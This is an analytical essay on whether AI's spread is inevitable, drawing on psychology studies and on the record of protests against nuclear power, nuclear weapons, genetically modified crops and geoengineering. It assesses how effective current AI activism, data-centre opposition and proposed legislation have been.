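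Sacasas finds it odd that people who are sure AI will spread work so hard to impose it. His examples are Ohio State University, which requires its students to learn AI, and Purdue, which requires "AI competency" for graduation. He calls this "manufactured inevitability". The universities could answer that they expect AI to spread anyway and want their graduates to be ready for employers who use it. But if many institutions reason this way, their requirements help cause the spread.

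The Senate hearings on AI contained a similar tension, with industry witnesses suggesting both that nobody could stop AI and that heavy regulation would stifle it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* calls this a contradiction, but it isn't quite one, because a witness can believe that AI will arrive somewhere in the world and that strict American rules would move it abroad. A witness who believes this, however, concedes that laws affect who builds the technology and where, which is much of what the argument over regulation is about.

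Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it removes responsibility from everyone who believes it. Psychologists have some evidence that expecting an outcome makes people more comfortable with it. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) describes a survey of 288 people just before the American presidential election of 2000, which varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate as more desirable when his chances seemed better, even if they opposed him. In a second study, 203 students showed the same tendency when judging possible changes in tuition fees. In both studies, the tendency appeared only when people cared about the outcome.

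People's attitudes toward a restriction may depend more on whether it is certain than on how likely it is. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told some students that their government had decided to lower city speed limits and that the change would definitely happen. These students liked the idea more than a comparison group did. Students who read that officials still had to vote and would probably approve the change liked it less than the comparison group did. A second study, with 258 Americans and a ban on using phones while driving, found the same reversal, even when the ban had only a small chance of failing. The effect did not appear in people who read about a ban in India, which suggests that the others were adjusting to their own situation.

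If the finding holds for technology, calling AI inevitable may calm opponents, while calling it 95% likely may provoke them. That would give promoters a strong reason to present a probable outcome as certain. But the first study had only 76 participants, and the result is somewhat at odds with the 2002 study, in which people warmed to outcomes that were merely likely. The results may differ because losing a freedom feels different from losing an election.

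People also adjust to changes after they happen. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, of a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the presidency of Donald Trump. In each, people viewed the new situation more favourably in the days just after it began than in the days just before. The bottle study was very small, surveying 29 people the day before the ban and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. If the effect is real, people's acceptance of a past technology is weak evidence that its opponents were wrong, since people may come to accept almost anything they can't avoid.

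Experiments on AI itself have produced more mixed results. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that an AI's prediction of what people would do could lead them to give up a guaranteed reward, even without social pressure. It concludes that such predictions narrow the range of futures people consider plausible for themselves. However, a prediction about a person's own next choice is very different from a forecast about an industry.

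In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague ran an experiment in which Americans read that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. Menon calls Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". If so, slogans about AI's future may change fewer minds than AI's promoters or Sacasas suppose. Neither experiment tested whether hearing that AI is inevitable makes people less willing to oppose it.

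A claim that AI's spread is inevitable can be true even if it serves the speaker. Suppose an observer gives a technology a 60% chance of spreading within ten years and then hears the company that sells it call its spread inevitable. If the company would say this whether or not it was true, the observer should stay at 60%, because the statement is no evidence that the technology will spread and the company's motive is no evidence that it won't. The same applies to campaigners who tell recruits that they can win, since few people would join if the campaigners said they expected to lose.

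## What protest movements have changed

Campaigners can judge their chances by what earlier movements achieved, but those achievements are hard to measure because protest usually coincides with other pressures. When a reactor melts down, people march, builders raise their cost estimates, and ministers voice doubts they had kept private. If the government cancels a planned reactor a year later, any of these could have been the reason. The counterfactual effect of protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and only the first can be observed.

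Protest also works partly through the other causes. Demonstrations can split a governing party, and opponents can raise a project's costs. Anyone who credits protest only with what costs and politicians can't explain will therefore underestimate its effect.

### How researchers estimate the effect

One way to judge whether protest affected a decision is to check the records for signs that the people who made it were thinking about protesters. In 1983, when millions of Americans supported a halt to the nuclear arms race, President Reagan told his secretary of state that if things got "hotter and hotter", perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader. A private remark like this is better evidence than a speech. But records can understate or overstate the influence of protest. Officials may not want to admit that protesters influenced them, because that would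 encourage more protests, while campaigners like to take credit.

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the movements against nuclear power in Sweden, the United States, France and West Germany. The movements opposed the same technology at about the same time, so he looked for the causes of their different results in the countries' political systems, specifically how easily outsiders could influence decisions and how well the government could carry them out. On his account, Sweden's government was open to outsiders and effective, so protesters could expect real changes in policy. France's was closed and effective, so it could ignore protesters and build reactors. The American and West German governments had more trouble carrying out their plans, and protesters there could obstruct reactors without winning a new policy.

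Dependence on imported energy is not a good alternative explanation for why some countries retreated from nuclear power and others didn't. According to an article in the magazine Resources, West Germany imported 58% of its energy and France 75%, yet their nuclear debates went very differently. Kitschelt adds that West Germany and Sweden, like France, had weak domestic energy industries, but both retreated from nuclear power.

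*Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) reviews the objections to Kitschelt's scheme. One is that the scheme is too static, because a country's institutions may hardly change while a movement grows, changes its tactics and fades. It also seems to explain movements' behavior better than the policies that result. Because it compares only four countries, almost any difference between them could account for the outcome.

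Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, calculated what share of the intended reactors in each of 18 rich democracies never came into use or had to close in the years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. He counted reactors that closed for purely technical or economic reasons as built, so that activists would not get credit for those closures. This is a better measure of activists' influence than nuclear power's share of electricity. Switzerland got 37% of its electricity from reactors and Canada only 12%, but Kolb judges that Swiss activists achieved far more, because Switzerland had planned a much larger programme.

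The strength of an anti-nuclear movement did not predict its success. France had one of the strongest, and some 40,000–60,000 people demonstrated against a reactor at Malville in 1977, but the national programme went ahead almost unchanged. Movements of only moderate strength kept nuclear power out of Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway. Disagreement among politicians was the best predictor of success, followed by hostile public opinion. Activists also did better in countries that did not yet have reactors.

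Luck mattered too. In 1978 the Austrian government held a referendum on opening the country's first nuclear power station, which was already built. It expected to win but lost by 50.47% to 49.53%, and the station never opened.

Kolb's results leave it unclear how much protest achieved. If demonstrations helped to split the politicians, some of the effect he finds for political conflict was due to the movement. But demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast, so governments would have cancelled some reactors anyway.

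The effect of costs is just as hard to separate from that of protest, because protest was partly why companies found reactors too expensive. Kolb cites an estimate that German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7 if court orders and changing safety rules had not delayed construction. Lawsuits contributed to these delays even though, as Kitschelt noted, no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

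Economists use a third method, comparing places before and after a protest. Suppose support for a law rises by five points in cities with large marches and by three points in cities with small ones. If the cities would otherwise have changed alike, the larger marches added two points. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, combined comparisons like this with national trends for 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the environment. The protests generated a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinions, votes or laws. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd, which increased both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on race. The method is good at detecting quick changes, but it could miss the effects of a movement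 that takes ten years to change a party's position.

### Harrison's estimates

Few people have tried to quantify the effect of protests against particular technologies. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, did so for cases he thought comparable to AI. He estimated how much the protests changed the probability of each outcome, and expressed his uncertainty as a range.

| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points | Other likely causes |
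|---|---|---|
| Harvard's SCoPEx geoengineering test does not go ahead | 30–60 | Doubts among scientists, changes in the team |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops | 30–50 | Food scares, little benefit to shoppers |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 | His own dislike of nuclear weapons |
| British researchers cancel the SPICE geoengineering test | 10–30 | A dispute over a patent |
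| The United States and the Soviet Union sign arms treaties | 5–15 | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms |
| Kazakhstan gives up its Soviet warheads | 5–15 | American money and diplomacy |
| Sweden renounces the bomb | 1–15 | Cost, doubts about its military value |

Harrison also gives protest some credit for Germany's exit from nuclear power (10–30 points) and for the first national bans on chlorofluorocarbons (5–25). His highest estimate, 40–70 points, is for specific cuts in emissions that Britain adopted in 2019 after the Extinction Rebellion protests. That estimate looks generous, at least for the net-zero target, because the government had asked its climate advisers about one in October 2018, before Extinction Rebellion began blocking bridges.

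These figures are informed guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on most cases, warns that he may have missed important factors, and discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. He also gets some details wrong, such as dating a letter in the SCoPEx case a year late. He spent 70–80 hours on genetically modified crops and surveyed six historians, so his estimate for that case deserves the most weight.

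The same percentage-point increase can also imply different chances that a ban depended on protest. If protest raised the chance of a ban from 20% to 60% and the ban happened, there is a two-thirds chance (40/60) that it would not have happened without protest, assuming protest never makes a ban less likely. If protest instead raised the chance from 60% to 100%, the increase is still 40 points, but the chance that the ban depended on protest is only 40%.

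### Modified crops in Europe

The European campaign against genetically modified crops is a good test of whether protest can affect a technology's spread, because no accident, shortage or rise in costs explains the result. Scientists had produced the first genetically modified plant by 1982, but in the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of the technology. American farmers adopted the crops quickly, and by 1999 the seeds were earning $2.3 billion a year worldwide. Monsanto, the leading company, spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign in Europe.

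Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The crops reached Europe in 1996, just as the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. News of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in 1997. Both events made people suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing to animals and food, though neither involved modified crops. Campaigners took advantage of this suspicion. Their protests were often tiny, and one group occupied a Monsanto office dressed as superheroes, but newspapers covered them heavily.

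After protests against genetically modified food, the major supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products between March 1998 and spring 1999. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had already approved, and in June 1999 five of them said they would block all new approvals. The halt on approvals lasted until 2004, when the European Union replaced it with strict rules on labelling and tracing.

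Europe's institutions helped the campaigners, as Kitschelt's approach would suggest. A handful of governments could block approvals for the whole Union, and Green parties sat in several of them. Shoppers also gave up very little by rejecting modified crops, which mainly saved farmers money. Even so, the food scares alone would probably not have singled out modified crops, and Harrison's estimate of 30–50 points seems reasonable.

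Europe still grows almost no genetically modified crops, roughly 0.1 million hectares in 2018 against more than 70 million in the United States. But its farm animals eat large amounts of modified soya from the Americas, so the protests did more to stop Europeans growing the crops than using them. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments also agreed to loosen the rules for newer methods, treating plants with a limited number of gene edits much like conventionally bred ones. Plants that carry genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules. Protesters therefore held back one version of the technology for more than 25 years, but its successor may spread without their having lost the original argument.

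### A balloon that never flew

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to release a small plume of particles high in the atmosphere and measure how they behaved, to learn whether people could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The team planned to test the balloon and its equipment first, without releasing anything, and moved that test from the American south-west to Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic, because of the pandemic.

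Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people who herd reindeer from Norway to Russia, and nobody had consulted them. On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee to oppose it, according to The Raven's *Saami indigenous back down Gates-funded geoengineering experiment*. Åsa Larsson-Blind, the council's vice president, told The Harvard Crimson that the test carried limited risks but that she objected to where it would lead. Within weeks, the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, suspended the flight. The committee recommended waiting for public consultation in Sweden, and the research team said on the Keutsch Group's website that it fully supported this.

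The SCoPEx balloon never flew. David Keith, one of the project's two founders, moved to the University of Chicago in spring 2023, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). The team suspended work that August, and in March 2024 the other founder, Frank Keutsch, gave up the experiment, as Shaw and Stock announced for Harvard in *An Update on SCoPEx*.

The people involved give different reasons for the experiment's end. Frumkin and Peng report that Keith blamed critical coverage and pressure from activists for making it harder to go ahead. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reports that Keutsch said it was time to pursue other research, but the article itself attributes the failure to opposition. *Another defeat for solar geoengineering* (2024), by the campaign group ETC Group, calls the outcome a victory for civil society.

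Protest very likely stopped the 2021 flight, because the suspension came weeks after the letter and the committee gave the missing consultation as its reason. It is less clear that protest ended the project three years later, after one of its founders had left. The result also depended on chance. If the pandemic had not moved the test to Sweden, the Saami would have had less reason to object and much less influence over the launch.

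AI Impacts doubts that small advocacy groups could have stopped geoengineering research alone. Only a minority of climate scientists supported the research, and the field's official position lent the campaigners legitimacy. The role of protest is also uncertain in the cancellation of the earlier SPICE test, in which British researchers planned to spray water from a balloon. More than 50 organisations signed a letter against the test in 2011, but the project's lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent.

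Interest in solar geoengineering has grown since. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met privately in November 2026 to discuss geoengineering.

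Gernot Wagner, who used to run Harvard's geoengineering research programme, had warned in Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* that when responsible researchers step back, they leave room for irresponsible ones. There is no evidence that Stardust exists because SCoPEx failed, and Harvard still studies geoengineering without the balloon, but the protest did nothing to restrain Stardust, a private company.

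Opposition to climate intervention now also comes from American lawmakers. Some states have banned it, and members of Congress have proposed a national ban. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues that false beliefs motivate these efforts. If such bans last, they may restrain the technology more than the Saami Council did, though the council would not share the reasons behind them.

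### Protest against nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Several million people signed its petitions, voters in nine states passed referendums in its favour, and about a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but later told them, "I'm with you."

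The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the fullest case that such protest mattered. In *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, his three-volume history of the movement, he uses government records and interviews to show that officials worried about protesters far more than they admitted. He credits the movement with helping to bring about the partial test ban of 1963 and Reagan's turn to arms control, and argues that Gorbachev took some of his ideas from Western peace campaigners. Wittner claims more than Harrison does. He is a peace activist himself, but his evidence that officials paid attention is strong.

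He has a harder time showing what those officials would have done otherwise. Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev needed to cut military spending. The freeze itself never happened. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983 and voted money for the new MX missile later that month. In 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019. Harrison's split between 20–40 points for Reagan's change of position and 5–15 for the treaties fits this record, since a president can change his rhetoric much more easily than the actions of both superpowers.

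In the 1950s the Swedish public and the leading Social Democrats mostly favoured a Swedish nuclear bomb, and by the end of the decade the country could have built one. The Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs helped turn opinion against the idea, and by the 1960s going ahead would have split the governing party. Sweden formally gave up the programme in 1968. Protest may have decided very little, though, because ministers also thought that a small arsenal might draw the country into a war without deterring one, and they wanted the money for the welfare state. Sweden has kept to its decision, but since joining NATO in 2024 it has had the protection of American nuclear weapons.

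The Kazakh antinuclear movement had a clearer effect on nuclear tests than on the warheads that Kazakhstan inherited. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov led protests against explosions at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet Union's largest test site, which led the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The site closed in 1991, and President Nursultan Nazarbayev acknowledged that the protests were a key reason. In 1992 Nazarbayev proposed keeping the warheads for a time because he feared Russia, and an American programme that paid for removing and destroying Soviet weapons helped to change his mind.

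### Movements that lost or won only in part

The Luddites are the standard example of hopeless resistance. In 1812 Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. Within a few years the movement had ended and the machines were spreading. The English farm workers who destroyed threshing machines across the south of the country in the Swing riots of 1830 had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return there on the old scale for years. Threshing machines saved farmers little where labour was cheap, so they were easy to give up.

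The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, has not achieved its main aim of getting Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. It helped persuade the Labour Party's conference to back the policy in 1960, but the party reversed the decision a year later. Labour adopted the policy again in the 1980s but had dropped it by the end of the decade, after losing the 1983 general election badly. In 2021 Britain raised the limit on its nuclear stockpile.

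The movement may still have had some effect abroad. Women camped outside the Greenham Common air base from 1981, but American cruise missiles arrived there in 1983. The missiles were removed by 1991 under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev had signed. If protest in Europe and America helped to produce that treaty, it helped to remove missiles that the women could not persuade their own government to refuse.

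American campaigners against modified crops faced the same companies as the Europeans but failed to stop the crops from spreading. More than 90% of the maize, soya beans and cotton grown in the United States is now modified. Californian voters narrowly rejected mandatory labels in 2012, and the federal law that Congress passed in 2016 lets companies meet its disclosure requirement with a code for shoppers to scan. American regulators had decided early that existing laws were enough, and no state could block a national approval as a European government could.

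Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat in 2004 after farmers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. European campaigners had changed a decision in North Dakota that American campaigners probably could not have changed alone. Their influence was limited, because farmers with a secure market at home, such as those who grow maize for animal feed, had much less reason to worry about foreign buyers.

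### Mistaking famous victories for good odds

Opponents of AI can make the determinist's mistake of counting only memorable cases. A campaigner might, for example, conclude from SCoPEx, the freeze and Europe's modified crops that the next protest will succeed.

The size of this mistake depends on which cases are counted. Harrison's summary lists seven findings, and he thinks protest had some influence in all of them. Under Laplace's rule of succession, seven out of seven gives an 89% chance (8/9) that the next movement will have some influence. But Harrison picked cases where protest might have mattered, whereas Gethin and Pons tried to include nearly all American protests over six years. Only one of the 14 protest waves they studied had clear effects beyond the internet, which gives about 13% (2/16) under the same rule. Neither figure is a forecast for AI, since few of the 14 waves concerned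 a technology and Gethin and Pons looked for larger effects than Harrison did. But a campaigner's initial estimate should be nearer the lower figure.

Kolb complains that scholars have mostly studied strong or successful movements, and Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, wants them to study failed strategies too. Hess also thinks that social movements often lack the resources to change an industry by themselves and need powerful allies, such as trade unions, small businesses or technology companies with different interests.

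Past protesters also had advantages that opponents of AI may lack. They stopped SCoPEx while it was a small university project, and universities are more sensitive to criticism than companies that have already invested billions. Harrison concludes that the best time to protest against AI might have been the 2010s, when he thinks universities dominated the research. Kolb's finding that it is easier to keep a technology out than to abandon it also suggests that early protest is more likely to succeed. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so its opponents are still trying to keep something out, but the industry that would build it is already large and rich.

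### Protest against AI

Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunities* that movements can produce many kinds of results, from media coverage to changes in the national budget. Protest against AI has so far been much more successful at getting attention than at winning favorable decisions.

In September 2025 activists held hunger strikes outside the offices of AI companies, including Google DeepMind's in London (Waite, 2025, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*). The London strikers wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say that his company would stop developing the most advanced models if the others did. They gave up within weeks without getting this. In January 2026 Hassabis said in an interview that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined. That was close to what the strikers had asked for, but he may well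 have held the view already, and no pause followed.

PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London in 2026. Pull the Plug's supporters care more about the harm AI does now than about a future catastrophe. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes a marcher who thought the two sides had to come together to make an impact. The campaign against genetically modified crops supports her view, since it combined environmentalists, consumer groups, farmers and churches. Several marchers also thought people mostly use AI for frivolous things such as memes. If most voters agreed, they would give up AI as easily as Europeans gave up modified soya, but people choose to use chatbots, whereas hardly any shoppers looked for modified soya.

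Unions have won more concrete results, though on a narrower question. American video game performers struck for almost a year and in 2025 won a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. Their success fits Kolb's account, in which disruption works when protesters withhold something that others need. Engineers at an AI company could withhold their work in the same way, but marchers have nothing comparable to withhold.

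Local opponents of data centres have changed the most decisions. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. These campaigns have an advantage over a march on DeepMind, because a town council can refuse a building permit and its members depend on local votes.

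Most residents who oppose data centres object to noise, water use and electricity bills, and a company can often satisfy them by moving or redesigning the project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a large data centre. The developer went ahead on the same site under the county's authority, with a cooling system that uses much less water. For AI as a whole, these protests probably raise costs and cause some delay, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

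On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest offering on record, and its shares closed up 17%, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The statement did not deter investors that day, though it may still affect regulators or future employees.

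In 2023 it was unclear whether any prominent politician supported even a pause in AI development, and campaigners had good reason to see this as their main weakness. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill's list of forbidden "precursor" traits would cover existing systems.

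The bill has not become law. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so this one shows only that the movement has some allies there. In Kitschelt's terms, the movement has gained some access to the political system but has not yet changed policy. Kolb found that political conflict predicted success better than protest size did, so a split among politicians would be a more promising sign than a larger march. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027.
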